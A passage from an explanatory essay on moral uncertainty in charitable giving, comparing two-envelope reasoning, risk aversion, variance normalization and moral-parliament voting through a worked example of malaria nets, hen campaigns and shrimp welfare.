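| Method B: a human, if a chicken is worth 1 | 100 | 1,000,000 | about 500,000 |

One human is therefore worth about 200 chickens under Method A and 500,000 under Method B. At Karnofsky's 2016 cost ratio of 10,000, hen campaigns do 50 times as much good as malaria nets under Method A, but only one-fiftieth as much under Method B. Both methods use the same credences and the same ratio of values within each view.

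The reversal comes from averaging ratios. Under Method A, the human-centric view can only lower a chicken's weight toward zero, which at most halves the average. Under Method B, the same view contributes a million to the average and the other view only 100.

Open Philanthropy found Method A more intuitive because it implies that more is at stake in the world if animals matter, which seemed correct. But Open Philanthropy had no clear principle for choosing between the methods, and thought the two views might measure value in different units, with no way to convert between them.

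Brian Tomasik gives a smaller example in Reducing Suffering's *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*. Someone can spare either one human or two elephants from pain, and is split evenly between counting every animal equally and weighting each by its number of neurons. For simplicity, Tomasik assumes that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. If the human is worth 1, the two elephants are worth either 2 or ½, which averages 1.25, so sparing the elephants looks better. If the two elephants together are worth 1, the human is worth either ½ or 2, which also averages 1.25, so sparing the human looks better.

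According to Tomasik, the problem can be solved if the doubt is factual. Suppose value depends on how many neurons fire per second in certain pleasure centers, and researchers have measured this in humans but not in elephants. On the same scale, the human's value is 1, and the two elephants' combined value is equally likely to be ½ or 2. The elephants' expected value is therefore 1.25, which makes them the better choice whether the person first considered the human or the elephants.

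If the doubt is moral, the theories have no shared scale. Multiplying all of a theory's values by 1,000 leaves its recommendations unchanged but changes the average across theories. If Tomasik multiplies the neuron-weighted theory's values by 1,000, the human's expected value becomes 500.5 and the elephants' becomes 251. Choosing a multiplier requires an intertheoretic comparison, a judgment that a difference in value on one moral theory is larger or smaller than a difference on another. Tomasik thinks any such choice is arbitrary.

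Tomasik therefore advises against averaging moral weights when the uncertainty is moral. Someone split evenly between valuing a chicken at two-thirds of a human and at one-tenth should not settle on the average, 0.38. He prefers to imagine a moral parliament in which factions, one for each weight, bargain and divide the resources between their projects. He accepts expected value for factual doubts about sentience, so his position supports the objection to giving "shrimp are not sentient" its own bucket, and it also supports shares for moral conflicts.

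### Whether human experience is the natural unit

Defenders of Method A argue that most doubt about animals' moral weight is factual. People know how bad pain is because they have felt it, and a burned hand hurts just as much whether the human brain has 86 billion neurons or 100 billion. But people don't know how far something similar happens in a hen. Defenders conclude that the human value should stay fixed while the hen's varies, as in Tomasik's factual version of the elephant case. Rethink Priorities follows this approach in its welfare ranges, always setting the human range at 1.

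No similar argument supports holding the value of a chicken fixed. People understand a chicken's suffering only by comparison with their own, and a chicken's welfare is a poor unit of measurement because the chicken might feel nothing.

Critics have applied the argument to intelligent aliens. Suppose humans and aliens each think the other species' experiences are equally likely to matter half as much or twice as much as their own. Humans who fix the value of their own experience at 1 give the aliens' experience an expected weight of 1.25, and the aliens do the same for humans. Each species would favor the other, although their situations are symmetrical. Someone who had lost all memory of pleasure and pain would have no reason to favor either species, but could predict favoring the other species once the memories returned, whatever those memories were like.

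Defenders reply that humans and aliens have different evidence, since neither knows what it is like to be the other. They add that someone without memories would need a prior over how intense experiences can be, and that finding their own experiences unusually intense should then make it less likely that the aliens' are twice as intense. The critics answer that they have never seen anyone compare animals by updating such a prior. The alien case weakens the claim that the human unit is uniquely correct, but it gives little support to Method B, because a chicken has no considered assessment of human welfare for a donor to adopt.

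Holding the human value fixed is also harder when the donor is unsure what makes a human life good. *Multiplier arguments are often flawed* considers a donor who gives a 50% chance to hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter. If hedonism is true, animal welfare work produces 500 units of good and global health work produces 1. If it is false, animal work produces 1 unit and health work produces 1,000. Health work has the higher expected value, 500.5 against 250.5, even though animal work produces 500 times as much good if hedonism is true.

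The result depends on which value the donor holds fixed across the two views. If health work is worth 1 on both, as in Method A, animal work is worth 500 on one and 0.001 on the other, so its expected value is about 250 times that of health work. The donor can instead fix the value of pain. If the other view counts pain as much as hedonism does but also values human flourishing, animal work is worth 500 on both views, and its expected value of 500 is almost the same as the 500.5 for health work.

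For this reason, some defenders of Method A limit it to comparisons within a single account of what matters. They would calculate a hen's expected weight separately under each account, then use buckets or a moral parliament to decide between the accounts. Their position is close to Tomasik's, although he doubts that moral theories can share a scale and they think many apparent differences between theories are factual. Both would give a share to the view that humans have special moral claims, but not to the hypothesis that shrimp feel nothing.

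### Treating non-sentience as a risk of achieving nothing

A donor who hesitates to spend money on animals that may feel nothing could instead be averse to risk. This requires separating the probability that an animal has moral status, meaning that its welfare matters at all, from the weight its welfare has if it does. Expected value multiplies the two, so a 50% chance of full weight counts the same as a certain weight of one half. A risk-averse donor distinguishes these cases because only the first is a gamble, which is why Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* keeps the two numbers separate in its model for a fund that covers several causes. The probability and the weight are also different questions, since someone can be certain that shrimp feel pain and still think that each feels very little.

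Rethink Priorities tested the effect of risk aversion on a hypothetical choice between helping shrimp and helping humans. It assumed a 10% chance that shrimp are sentient. One program raises the welfare of 100 million shrimp from −0.01 to 0 each, and the other raises the welfare of 1,000 humans from 10 to 50 each. The shrimp program does 1,000,000 units of good if shrimp are sentient and none otherwise, so its expected value is 100,000 units. The human program is certain to do 40,000 units of good, so a risk-neutral donor chooses the shrimp program.

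A donor who especially wants to avoid the worst outcomes favors the shrimp program by a wider margin, because the worst outcome is that shrimp are suffering in enormous numbers and nobody has helped them. Rethink Priorities used a rule from the philosopher Lara Buchak that gives good outcomes less weight by squaring their probabilities. The 90% chance that shrimp are not suffering counts as 81%, so the donor acts as if sentience were 19% likely instead of 10%. The shrimp program's lead over the human one grows from 60,000 to 150,000.

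Aversion to achieving nothing has the opposite effect. This donor multiplies the difference a program would make by the square of its probability. The shrimp program scores 0.1² × 1,000,000 = 10,000, and the human program still scores 40,000. With these numbers, the donor prefers the human program unless shrimp have more than a 20% chance of being sentient, whereas a risk-neutral donor would switch at 4%. Because hens are both numerous and likely to be sentient, a program for a million chickens beats the other two in Rethink Priorities' model under expected value and both kinds of risk aversion.

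The philosopher Tomasz Zuradzki raises a related problem in a commentary on Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience*, a book about taking precautions when sentience is uncertain. He asks for a clearer distinction between forms of risk aversion, because they have different policy implications. In the shrimp example, being cautious could mean spending more on shrimp or spending less.

Another kind of risk aversion comes from distrust of the probability estimates. Rethink Priorities compares two people who both put the chance of a coin landing heads at 50%. Matt has watched the coin land 1,000 times, while Pat knows nothing about it. Each can take a sure $1 or a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $5 on tails. The bet is worth $2.50 on average, but Pat might reasonably take the dollar because Pat's 50% is only a guess. Estimates of shrimp sentience are more like Pat's estimate than Matt's.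 A donor who distrusts them could favor humans or pay for research on sentience, without needing a human-centric bucket.

Aversion to achieving nothing is controversial. Hilary Greaves and colleagues object that it concerns the donor's own role in doing good, and that someone who cares about the world should care only about how the world turns out. In an example adapted from theirs, the world will contain either 0 or 10 units of good, with equal probability, if the donor does nothing. Program A adds 10 units either way, so the total will be 10 or 20. Program B adds 21 units in the first case and nothing in the second, so the total will be 21 or 10. B gives the better prospects for the world, but squaring the probabilities gives A a score of 10 and B a score of 5.25. Rethink Priorities replies that the number of possible futures an action improves may matter in itself, as well as how good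 the best ones are.

A donor who wants to avoid achieving nothing might still spread money across many kinds of small animals. Rethink Priorities considers five kinds, including shrimp and honeybees, each with a 10% chance of being sentient. It puts the chance of helping at least one sentient kind at 50%, but if the chances are independent, it is about 41%. The chance would be even lower if all these animals inherited sentience, or the lack of it, from a common ancestor.

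Squaring the probabilities does not stop swamping in the three-view example. Malaria nets are worth 1 on every view, hen campaigns have a 0.5 chance of being worth 100, and shrimp welfare has a 0.2 chance of being worth 5,000. The table shows each program's score when the donor raises the probabilities to different powers. A higher power represents a stronger aversion to achieving nothing.

| Power | Malaria nets | Hen campaigns | Shrimp welfare |
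|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 1 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 25 | 200 |
| 5 | 1 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.06 |

Shrimp welfare still wins easily at the second power. Hens win at the fifth, and the nets win only at the seventh, when the donor treats a 50% chance as if it were less than 1%. At every power, the whole budget goes to the program with the highest score. The result still depends on the size of the claimed benefit. If shrimp welfare were worth ten times as much on the shrimp-inclusive view, it would score 16 at the fifth power and receive the budget instead of hens.

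## Putting moral theories on a common scale by their variance

Variance normalization, unlike aversion to achieving nothing, directly adjusts the size of the benefits that each theory assigns. It rescales each theory's values so that their variance across the options is the same for every theory, and then takes the credence-weighted sum as before.

### Why MEC needs a common unit

The values in a moral theory are usually like temperatures, in that the differences between them are meaningful but the zero point and the unit are conventions. Moving the zero point doesn't affect which option wins under MEC, because it changes every option's expected value equally, but changing the unit can, as it did in Tomasik's elephant example. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, warn that a theory measured in "micro-utils" would get far too much weight next to one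 measured in "utils", only because its numbers would be bigger.

In the three-view example, shrimp welfare wins because a dollar for nets is worth 1 on all three views. If the donor multiplies the human-centric row by 2,000, the expected value of nets becomes 0.5 × 2,000 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1,000.5, just above the 1,000 for shrimp welfare. This rescaling is consistent with the human-centric view, because nets remain the only option with any value on that view, whatever the multiplier.

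MEC therefore depends on intertheoretic comparisons, without which the expected values are undefined. They are also undefined when a theory only ranks the options, or only sorts them into permitted and forbidden. Tarsney points out in *Vive la Différence?* that a position in a ranking cannot be multiplied by a probability.

### Comparing theories through shared judgments

One way to find a common unit for two theories is to look for something they agree on. MacAskill's *Normative Uncertainty* (2014) describes a doctor with one vial of a drug and three patients, a human and two chimpanzees. The whole vial would cure either the human or both chimpanzees. Splitting it would bring the human to 99% of full health and each chimpanzee to 50%. The doctor gives equal credence to two views, that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. A cured human is worth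 100 on both views, which fixes the scale. Treating only the human or only the chimpanzees then has an expected value of 100, while splitting the vial has an expected value of 149.

MacAskill and colleagues defend this comparison for any two theories that differ only in whose welfare counts. If two utilitarians agree about humans but disagree about animals, it seems obvious that saving a human life is worth the same on both their theories. The three-view example uses this kind of comparison.

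Agreement between two theories does not always produce a consistent exchange rate, though. Suppose utilitarianism values a life at its length in years, while prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, values it at the square root of that length. Both theories imply that saving two identical people is twice as good as saving one, but using the saving of one person as the common unit gives different exchange rates for people of different ages. Saving a 16-year-old who would live nine more years is worth 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism, a rate of 9 to 1. Saving a 64-year-old who would also live nine more years is worth 9 on utilitarianism and √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on prioritarianism, a rate of about 17 to 1.

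Comparisons involving animals can be ambiguous too. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Thomas, who thinks human welfare is ten times as valuable as animal welfare because humans are rational. He then decides that the two are equally valuable. He may have concluded that rationality adds nothing, so that human welfare is worth less than he thought. Or he may have concluded that animals are rational in the relevant sense, so that animal welfare is worth more. His new theory ranks the options identically either way, but ten times as much is at stake in the second version. (The two-envelope problem turns on the same choice of which value to hold fixed.)

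### Equalizing the range or the variance

Other methods ignore what the theories are about and use only the pattern of their numbers. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best option as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. This is range normalization, and it replaces each value with

(CWᵢ(A) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where minᵢ and maxᵢ are the lowest and highest values on theory Tᵢ. Every theory's values then run from 0 to 1.

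Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue for equalizing the variance instead. The variance is the average squared distance of a theory's values from their mean, and the standard deviation σᵢ is its square root. With μᵢ for the mean, each value becomes

(CWᵢ(A) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Statisticians call this a z-score. If a theory values all the options equally, σᵢ is zero and the theory is left out of the calculation, which doesn't affect the choice.

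Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object that range normalization depends only on the two extreme options. They imagine Sophie, who has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which every act is either fine or absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to the door, and she can save her family by lying. Equalizing the ranges makes the lie as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so she should tell the truth. The same would hold if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%. Equalizing the variance reduces this effect. The absolutist theory puts every option at one extreme or the other, so its variance is large for its range, and equalizing the variance narrows the gap between its two values.

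### The argument from equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge these methods by a principle of equal say, under which theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions. They give two arguments that variance normalization satisfies this principle best.

One argument for equalizing variance treats a theory's values for n options as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Theories that value all the options equally have no influence on the choice, and their points form a straight line. A theory has more influence the further it is from that line, and this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of its values. In the three-view example, the human-centric view is the point (1, 0, 0), about 0.8 from the line. The shrimp-inclusive view is about 4,000 from it, nearly 5,000 times as far. To have equal influence, the two views must be rescaled to the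 same distance, which gives them the same variance.

This argument depends on using straight-line distance. If distance is instead the sum of the differences along each axis, the argument supports equalizing the average distance from the median option. If it is the largest single difference, the argument supports equalizing the range. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find straight-line distance the most natural measure because it treats all directions alike, but they admit that it is not obviously correct.

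The other argument starts from voting power, the chance that one vote decides an election. Suppose an agent gains a tiny amount of credence in a theory. For theories to have equal say, this gain must improve the agent's decisions by the same expected amount, measured on the theory's own scale, whichever theory it is. If two options differ in value by d under the theory, the extra credence has a chance proportional to d of reversing the choice between them, and the reversal is worth d. The expected improvement is therefore proportional to d², so the quantity to equalize is the variance, which is an average of squares. Considering only the chance of changing the decision would instead lead to equalizing the average absolute difference between options.

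The proof also requires that, before any particular decision, no option is more likely than another to come out ahead, and that the presence of one option isn't evidence about which others will be available. A donor choosing among the same few programs every year knows much more than these conditions allow.

Variance is the only measure that both arguments can support, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively conclude that it is the best. But Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with them, wrote in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the work had in a certain sense failed, because they did not find one clearly superior method.

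### The three-view example after normalization

For the human-centric view, the values are 1, 0 and 0, and their mean is ⅓. The squared distances from the mean are 4/9, 1/9 and 1/9, which average 2/9, so the standard deviation is about 0.47. The same calculation gives about 46.9 for the hen-inclusive view and 2,334 for the shrimp-inclusive view. The table shows each value divided by its view's standard deviation, without subtracting the mean. Subtracting the mean would lower all three options' final scores by the same amount.

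| Option | Human-centric (credence 0.5) | Hen-inclusive (0.3) | Shrimp-inclusive (0.2) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 2.12 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | **1.07** |
| Hen campaigns | 0 | 2.13 | 0.04 | **0.65** |
| Shrimp welfare | 0 | 0 | 2.14 | **0.43** |

Shrimp welfare falls from first place to last. Multiplying the shrimp-inclusive row by ten would no longer help shrimp welfare, because the row's standard deviation would also be ten times as large. Normalization changes which option scores highest, but the donor still spends the whole budget on that option, which is now nets. Dividing the money $50, $30 and $20, as the three buckets do, would score only about 0.8. If returns diminished and the scales stayed fixed, the donor would start to fund hens once another dollar for nets did about 60% as much good as the first.

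In this example the method comes close to following the most probable view. Each view puts nearly all its value on one option, so each option's score is about 2.1 times the credence in the view that favors it. Range normalization has much the same effect, with scores of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Variance normalization can instead favor an option that does well on several views. In the case of the doctor, splitting the vial scores 3.18, against 2.13 for either alternative.

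### How the menu changes the scales

The standard deviations depend on which options the donor includes. Suppose shrimp welfare becomes unavailable. The values for nets and hens are 1 and 0 on the human-centric view, and 1 and 100 on both other views. With only two options, every theory that prefers one to the other has the same normalized difference between them, so the method adds up the credence on each side. The human-centric view has 0.5, and so do the other two combined. Nets and hens therefore tie, although nets were well ahead with shrimp welfare included. If the donor had shifted 0.01 of credence from the human-centric view to the shrimp-inclusive view, removing shrimp welfare would have moved the whole budget from nets to hens.

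Adding an option that nobody would choose can do the same. Suppose the list also includes a program that harms people and is worth −5 per dollar on all three views. This raises the standard deviation of the human-centric view from 0.47 to 2.35, so the difference between nets and the animal programs becomes small relative to that view's standard deviation. The other two standard deviations fall slightly.

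| Options | Nets | Hens | Shrimp | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original three | 1.07 | 0.65 | 0.43 | Nets |
| Without shrimp welfare | 1.01 | 1.01 | – | Tie |
| With a harmful program added | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.46 | Hens |

Other ways of normalizing have the same problem. According to Armstrong, a normalization can be independent of irrelevant alternatives only if it lets one theory determine every choice or permits outcomes that are worse than an available alternative on every theory.

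Counting one option as two also changes the scales. MacAskill and colleagues give two theories the values 18, 16, 6, 0 and 10, 4, 4, 22 for the same four options. Both sets of values have a variance of 54. If the agent separately lists two equivalent ways to carry out the fourth option, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2. The second theory's values would then have to be scaled down relative to the first's, although nothing of moral importance has changed.

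Their solution is to give each option a measure, which is its share of the space of possibilities, and the shares add up to 1. Options with larger shares get more weight in the mean and the variance. Splitting an option in two also splits its share, so both variances stay at 54.

The donor then has to choose the shares, and this choice can make shrimp welfare win again. The calculations above gave each option an equal share. If shrimp welfare instead gets 2% and nets and hens get 49% each, the standard deviation of the shrimp-inclusive view drops from 2,334 to about 695, because almost all the weight is now on options with low values. Shrimp welfare then scores 1.44, against 1.01 for nets and 0.63 for hens. With the remainder split evenly between nets and hens, shrimp welfare wins whenever its share is below about 4%. A donor could reasonably defend either set of shares, since opportunities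 as good as the shrimp program may well be rare.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose taking the measure from the agent's fundamental prior, the probabilities the agent would give to facing various options before seeing any evidence, so that the scales don't change as the agent learns. They also prefer to normalize over all the decisions the agent might face, which they call the broad approach. The calculations above use the narrow approach, which normalizes within each decision.

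Narrow normalization can lead to cycles. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.4 in a theory that ranks C above B above A, 0.3 in one that ranks A above C above B, and 0.3 in one that ranks B above A above C. When only two options are available, the agent chooses the one favored by theories with more total credence. The agent therefore chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, raises a further problem. Suppose an agent is evenly split between two theories and is about to hear an argument that will raise their credence in one of them to 0.6. They will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 on the newly favored theory and 1 on the other. Someone who always follows the most probable theory takes the risk. Narrow variance normalization recommends the same, since there are only two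 options. But whichever theory is true, the argument has only a 60% chance of favoring it, so the risky plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on both theories, which is less than the safe plan's 4. Gustafsson argues that variance normalization shares this fault with other methods that avoid intertheoretic comparisons.

Methods that respond to comparisons across theories can also prefer one option to another that every theory ranks higher. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that this can happen when an agent's credences shift with the context, if every pattern of credences arises in some context. MEC with a single fixed set of credences does not have this problem.

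Despite the cycles, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favor the narrow approach. An agent can list the options in front of them, but nobody knows where malaria nets rank among all possible actions. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that the broad approach is hard to use, but they are describing what makes a choice correct and think that a practical procedure is a separate matter. A donor can therefore use the narrow approach and get unstable results, or try the broad approach, which is more stable but can't be applied with confidence.

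### Whether normalization erases real stakes

A donor who comes to believe that shrimp matter would normally conclude that more is at stake than they had thought. But normalization keeps the total spread of value the same, so counting shrimp reduces the value assigned to humans. Before normalization, a dollar for nets was worth 1 on all three views. Afterward, it is worth 2.12 on the human-centric view and 0.0004 on the shrimp-inclusive one, about 5,000 times less, even though saving a child is no less important on the shrimp-inclusive view.

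MacAskill and colleagues make this objection themselves, against anyone who thinks that normalization reveals how theories really compare. They consider a world with 100 humans and no animals, and another with 100 humans and 800 animals, where each animal counts half as much as a human. The two worlds are worth 100 each on a humans-only theory, and 100 and 500 on a theory that includes animals. If we add an empty world worth 0 on both theories, equalizing the ranges makes the 100 humans worth only a fifth as much on the animal-inclusive theory as on the humans-only one. Equalizing the variance makes them worth about 22% as much.

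They still defend variance normalization for theories that can't be compared. If there is no fact about how two theories' units relate, there is no fact about which has more at stake, so normalizing doesn't erase a real difference in stakes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that an agent might normalize even when the true comparison is known, to keep unlikely theories from dominating. In their example, someone is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism but gives a little credence to a theory on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. Under MEC, this person should almost never lie, even to save billions of people.

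Critics reply that a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly. Equal say does seem easier to justify when the parties are people. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) applies the same kind of rescaling to a group whose members each have a minimum they will accept from a lottery over the options. The method subtracts each member's average utility from their utilities and divides by the length of the resulting vector, which is the standard deviation times the square root of the number of options. A member's shortfall from their minimum then cannot count for more just because they reported bigger numbers. A moral theory has no interests to protect, so the case for giving it equal say has to rest on the agent's wish to avoid fanaticism or on the lack of any true comparison between theories.

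The defense from incomparability covers only part of the three-view example. The hen-inclusive and shrimp-inclusive views may differ only about which animals count, and then the defenders' own approach is to compare them through shared judgments. That leaves the human-centric view as the only one that might need normalizing, for instance if it rests on special obligations to other people. The result then depends on how the donor combines the two animal views:

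- Ecoffet and Lehman, following MacAskill's earlier work, first merge comparable theories into one by MEC. The merged animal view has a credence of 0.5 and, as in the two-bucket division, a dollar is worth 1 for nets, 100 for hens and 2,000 for shrimp. After variance normalization, shrimp welfare beats nets by 1.09 to 1.06.
- MacAskill and colleagues very tentatively prefer to leave the two views separate and divide both by the standard deviation of all their values pooled together, about 1,849. Nets then beat shrimp welfare by 1.06 to 0.54.

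A technical choice about the order of the steps therefore decides whether the whole budget goes to shrimp or to nets.

Makins proposes basing the common unit on the agent's desires instead. The agent asks how much they would desire each option if a given theory were true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it. These desires balance morality against self-interest, and because they all belong to one person, theories with different units no longer need converting. Makins argues that this also prevents swamping, because a person's desires need not grow in proportion to a theory's values. But whether it does depends on how strong those desires are. Suppose a donor has a credence of 0.2 in the shrimp-inclusive view, and their desire to fund nets is 1 on each of the three views. Shrimp welfare still beats nets if the donor, supposing the shrimp-inclusive view were true, would want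 to fund it more than five times as much as nets.

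## Moral parliaments that decide by vote

Voting can combine moral theories without putting them on a common scale. In *Moral Uncertainty: Towards a Solution?*, Nick Bostrom (2009) sketched a model that he was developing with Toby Ord. Delegates represent each theory in an imagined parliament, and their numbers reflect the agent's credence in that theory. They bargain for support on various issues and then vote, and the agent does what the parliament decides.

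Bostrom gives the example of someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total happiness. The egoist delegates get their way on most issues, but the utilitarian delegates can give up influence on some issues in return for support on the ones they care about most. The person might then donate part of their income to research on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) and otherwise live completely selfishly.

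Bostrom called the model a kind of metaphor and left much of it unspecified. In a later comment, reposted in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* (2014), a LessWrong thread about formalizing the model, he said the model had no rule for setting the agenda and that voting systems have known problems. He wanted to forbid blackmail between delegates but had not fully worked out what would count as blackmail.

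### Proportional chances voting

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes much of the procedure. In the simplest version, each moral theory gets one delegate for every percentage point of credence the agent has in it, which makes a parliament of 100. The agent uses common sense to choose which motions to put. Before voting, the delegates can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote on each motion. Under proportional chances voting, an option's probability of winning equals its share of the votes, so an option with 30 of the 100 votes has a 30% chance.

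Under plurality voting, the option with the most votes wins, so a party with 51 of 100 delegates can ignore the other 49. Proportional chances voting gives the same party a 49% chance of losing, and so a reason to look for an option the others would also vote for.

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) illustrates this with a rescue case. Ten giraffes are trapped in one flooding mine shaft and 20 canaries in another. A rescuer who blocks one shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns all those in the other. If the rescuer blocks neither, six giraffes and 12 canaries survive. The rescuer is torn between Peter Singer's view, on which every animal counts equally, and Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary's claim is assumed to be a quarter as strong as a giraffe's.

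| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 18 | 9 |

Suppose Singer's view has 70 delegates and Kagan's has 30. Without a deal, the canaries have a 70% chance of rescue and the giraffes 30%. This lottery is worth 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 17 on Singer's view and 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft is worth 18 and 9, so all 100 delegates vote for it. A simple majority vote would save the canaries and drown every giraffe. (Kaczmarek and colleagues value the compromise at 16 and 8, a little less than the number of survivors implies. With those values, the larger party would accept it only if it had fewer than 60 delegates.)

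In Bostrom's proposal, as in Newberry and Ord's, the delegates negotiate and vote believing that a lottery will follow, but the option with the most votes wins. The lottery isn't run because it could select an option that almost everyone had rejected. Members of a real parliament would eventually notice the deception, but an agent can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't know about it.

Newberry and Ord think this preserves the incentive to compromise and protects minorities from the majority. But it protects minorities only when a compromise exists. Otherwise, delegates vote for their favorites and the most popular option wins.

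Newberry and Ord also apply the procedure to Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and want the pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 care about vertebrates but not clams and want the linguine, ten care about all animals and want the curry, and 20 object only to pork. Following the most probable theory, known as My Favorite Theory, leads to the pie. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible leads to the linguine, which 50 delegates accept. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, because all 60 delegates outside the human-welfare party would bargain against the pie, the ten who care about all animals would bargain against the linguine, and nobody strongly objects to the curry. The case doesn't quantify how strongly delegates prefer each option, so this is a judgment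 about how the negotiations would go.

Newberry and Ord also argue that maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) is poor at finding compromises. Suppose option A is worth 10 on one theory and 1 on another, B is worth 1 and 10, and C is worth 5 on both. MEC never selects C, whatever the credences and however the agent compares the two scales, because A and B average 5.5 on each theory. Some parliaments could choose C, which they count as an advantage. But risk-neutral delegates would not choose it under proportional chances voting. If the parties have equal seats, the lottery between A and B is worth 5.5 to each. If the seats are unequal, the lottery is worth even more to the larger party, which would refuse C.

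### Other methods as parliaments with different rules

Newberry and Ord suggest that several existing approaches to moral uncertainty are parliaments with different rules:

- My Favorite Theory gives the party with the most delegates absolute power.
- Choosing the option most likely to be permissible is approval voting, in which delegates can vote for as many options as they like. They may not make deals or vote tactically.
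- MEC is range voting, in which delegates give every option a score and the highest total wins, again without deals or tactics.

An agent's method of comparing theories then becomes a rule about what scores delegates may give. Range normalization requires every delegate to give its worst option 0 and its best option 1, while variance normalization requires every delegate's scores to have the same variance.

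Newberry and Ord acknowledge that if every approach is a kind of parliament, the idea may add little of substance, though it makes the approaches easier to compare. Using the term this broadly also means that a parliament does not automatically prevent swamping. If the shrimp-inclusive delegates in the three-view example can give shrimp welfare a score of 5,000 when nobody else gives any option more than 100, shrimp welfare gets the whole budget.

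### Voting on the three-view example

The parliament for the three-view example has 50 human-centric, 30 hen-inclusive and 20 shrimp-inclusive delegates. If each votes for the best program on their own view, plurality voting gives the whole budget to malaria nets. A real lottery would give nets a 50% chance of the whole budget, hens 30% and shrimp 20%.

The Borda count uses the delegates' full rankings. An option's score on a view is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. MacAskill and colleagues multiply these scores by credence and add them up. On the human-centric view, nets score 2, while hens and shrimp are tied at −1 each. On the hen-inclusive view, hens score 2, nets 0 and shrimp −2. On the shrimp-inclusive view, shrimp score 2, hens 0 and nets −2. The totals are:

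- Malaria nets: 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.6
- Hen campaigns: 0.5 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.1
- Shrimp welfare: 0.5 × (−1) + 0.3 × (−2) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.7

Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* also covers ranked choice voting, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-choice votes and transfers those votes to the delegates' next choices. Here it eliminates shrimp welfare, whose 20 votes go to hens, leaving hens and nets tied.

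| Rule | Nets | Hens | Shrimp | Expected choiceworthiness of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 50 votes | 30 votes | 20 votes | 100 |
| Real lottery | 50% chance | 30% chance | 20% chance | 21,550 |
| Ranked choice, final round | 50 votes | 50 votes | Eliminated | 100 or 5,000 |
| Borda count | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 100 |

All four rules prevent swamping, since multiplying the shrimp-inclusive values by ten would not change any votes. But MEC would achieve an expected value of 100,000, and by that standard plurality and the Borda count give up 99.9% of the value. The lottery does as well as the three buckets on average, but it spends everything on one program. A donor with a large budget could hold a separate lottery for each dollar, which would divide the money almost as the buckets do.

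The delegates could also propose that division, $50 for nets, $30 for hens and $20 for shrimp, as a separate option. With constant returns, it is worth the same to each party as the lottery, so they have no reason to vote for it. If returns diminished, every party would prefer it to the lottery. However, once every possible allocation is on the ballot, each worldview is likely to have a different favorite. Rethink Priorities therefore expects plurality voting without negotiation to give the same result as My Favorite Theory in most cases.

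Delegates' belief in the lottery can also work against a majority. Suppose one seat moves from the human-centric party to the shrimp-inclusive one, leaving 49, 30 and 21. If the shrimp-inclusive delegates know that the option with the most votes will win, they should vote for hens, which would beat nets by 51 to 49. But if they expect a lottery, a 21% chance of 5,000 per dollar is worth 1,050 to them, while raising the hens' chance by 21 percentage points is worth only 21. So they vote for shrimp, and nets win with 49 votes even though 51 delegates prefer hens to nets.

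MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda count only for theories that rank options without saying how much better one is than another. Its strength is that it rewards broad support. In one of their cases, a judge believes that a defendant is innocent but expects a deadly riot if she acquits him. She has a credence of 0.35 in a theory that ranks conviction first, 0.34 in one that ranks a retrial first and 0.31 in one that ranks acquittal first. The first and third theories rank a retrial second. Plurality voting favors conviction, but the Borda count favors a retrial.

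The Borda count discards any information about how much better one option is than another on a given theory. Suppose options A, B and C are worth 10, 9 and 0 on one theory and 0, 90 and 100 on another, with equal credence in each. B is nearly the best on both theories, but all three options get a Borda score of zero. In the three-view example, shrimp welfare would do no worse if it were worth 101 per dollar instead of 5,000.

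### Grave harms and vote trading

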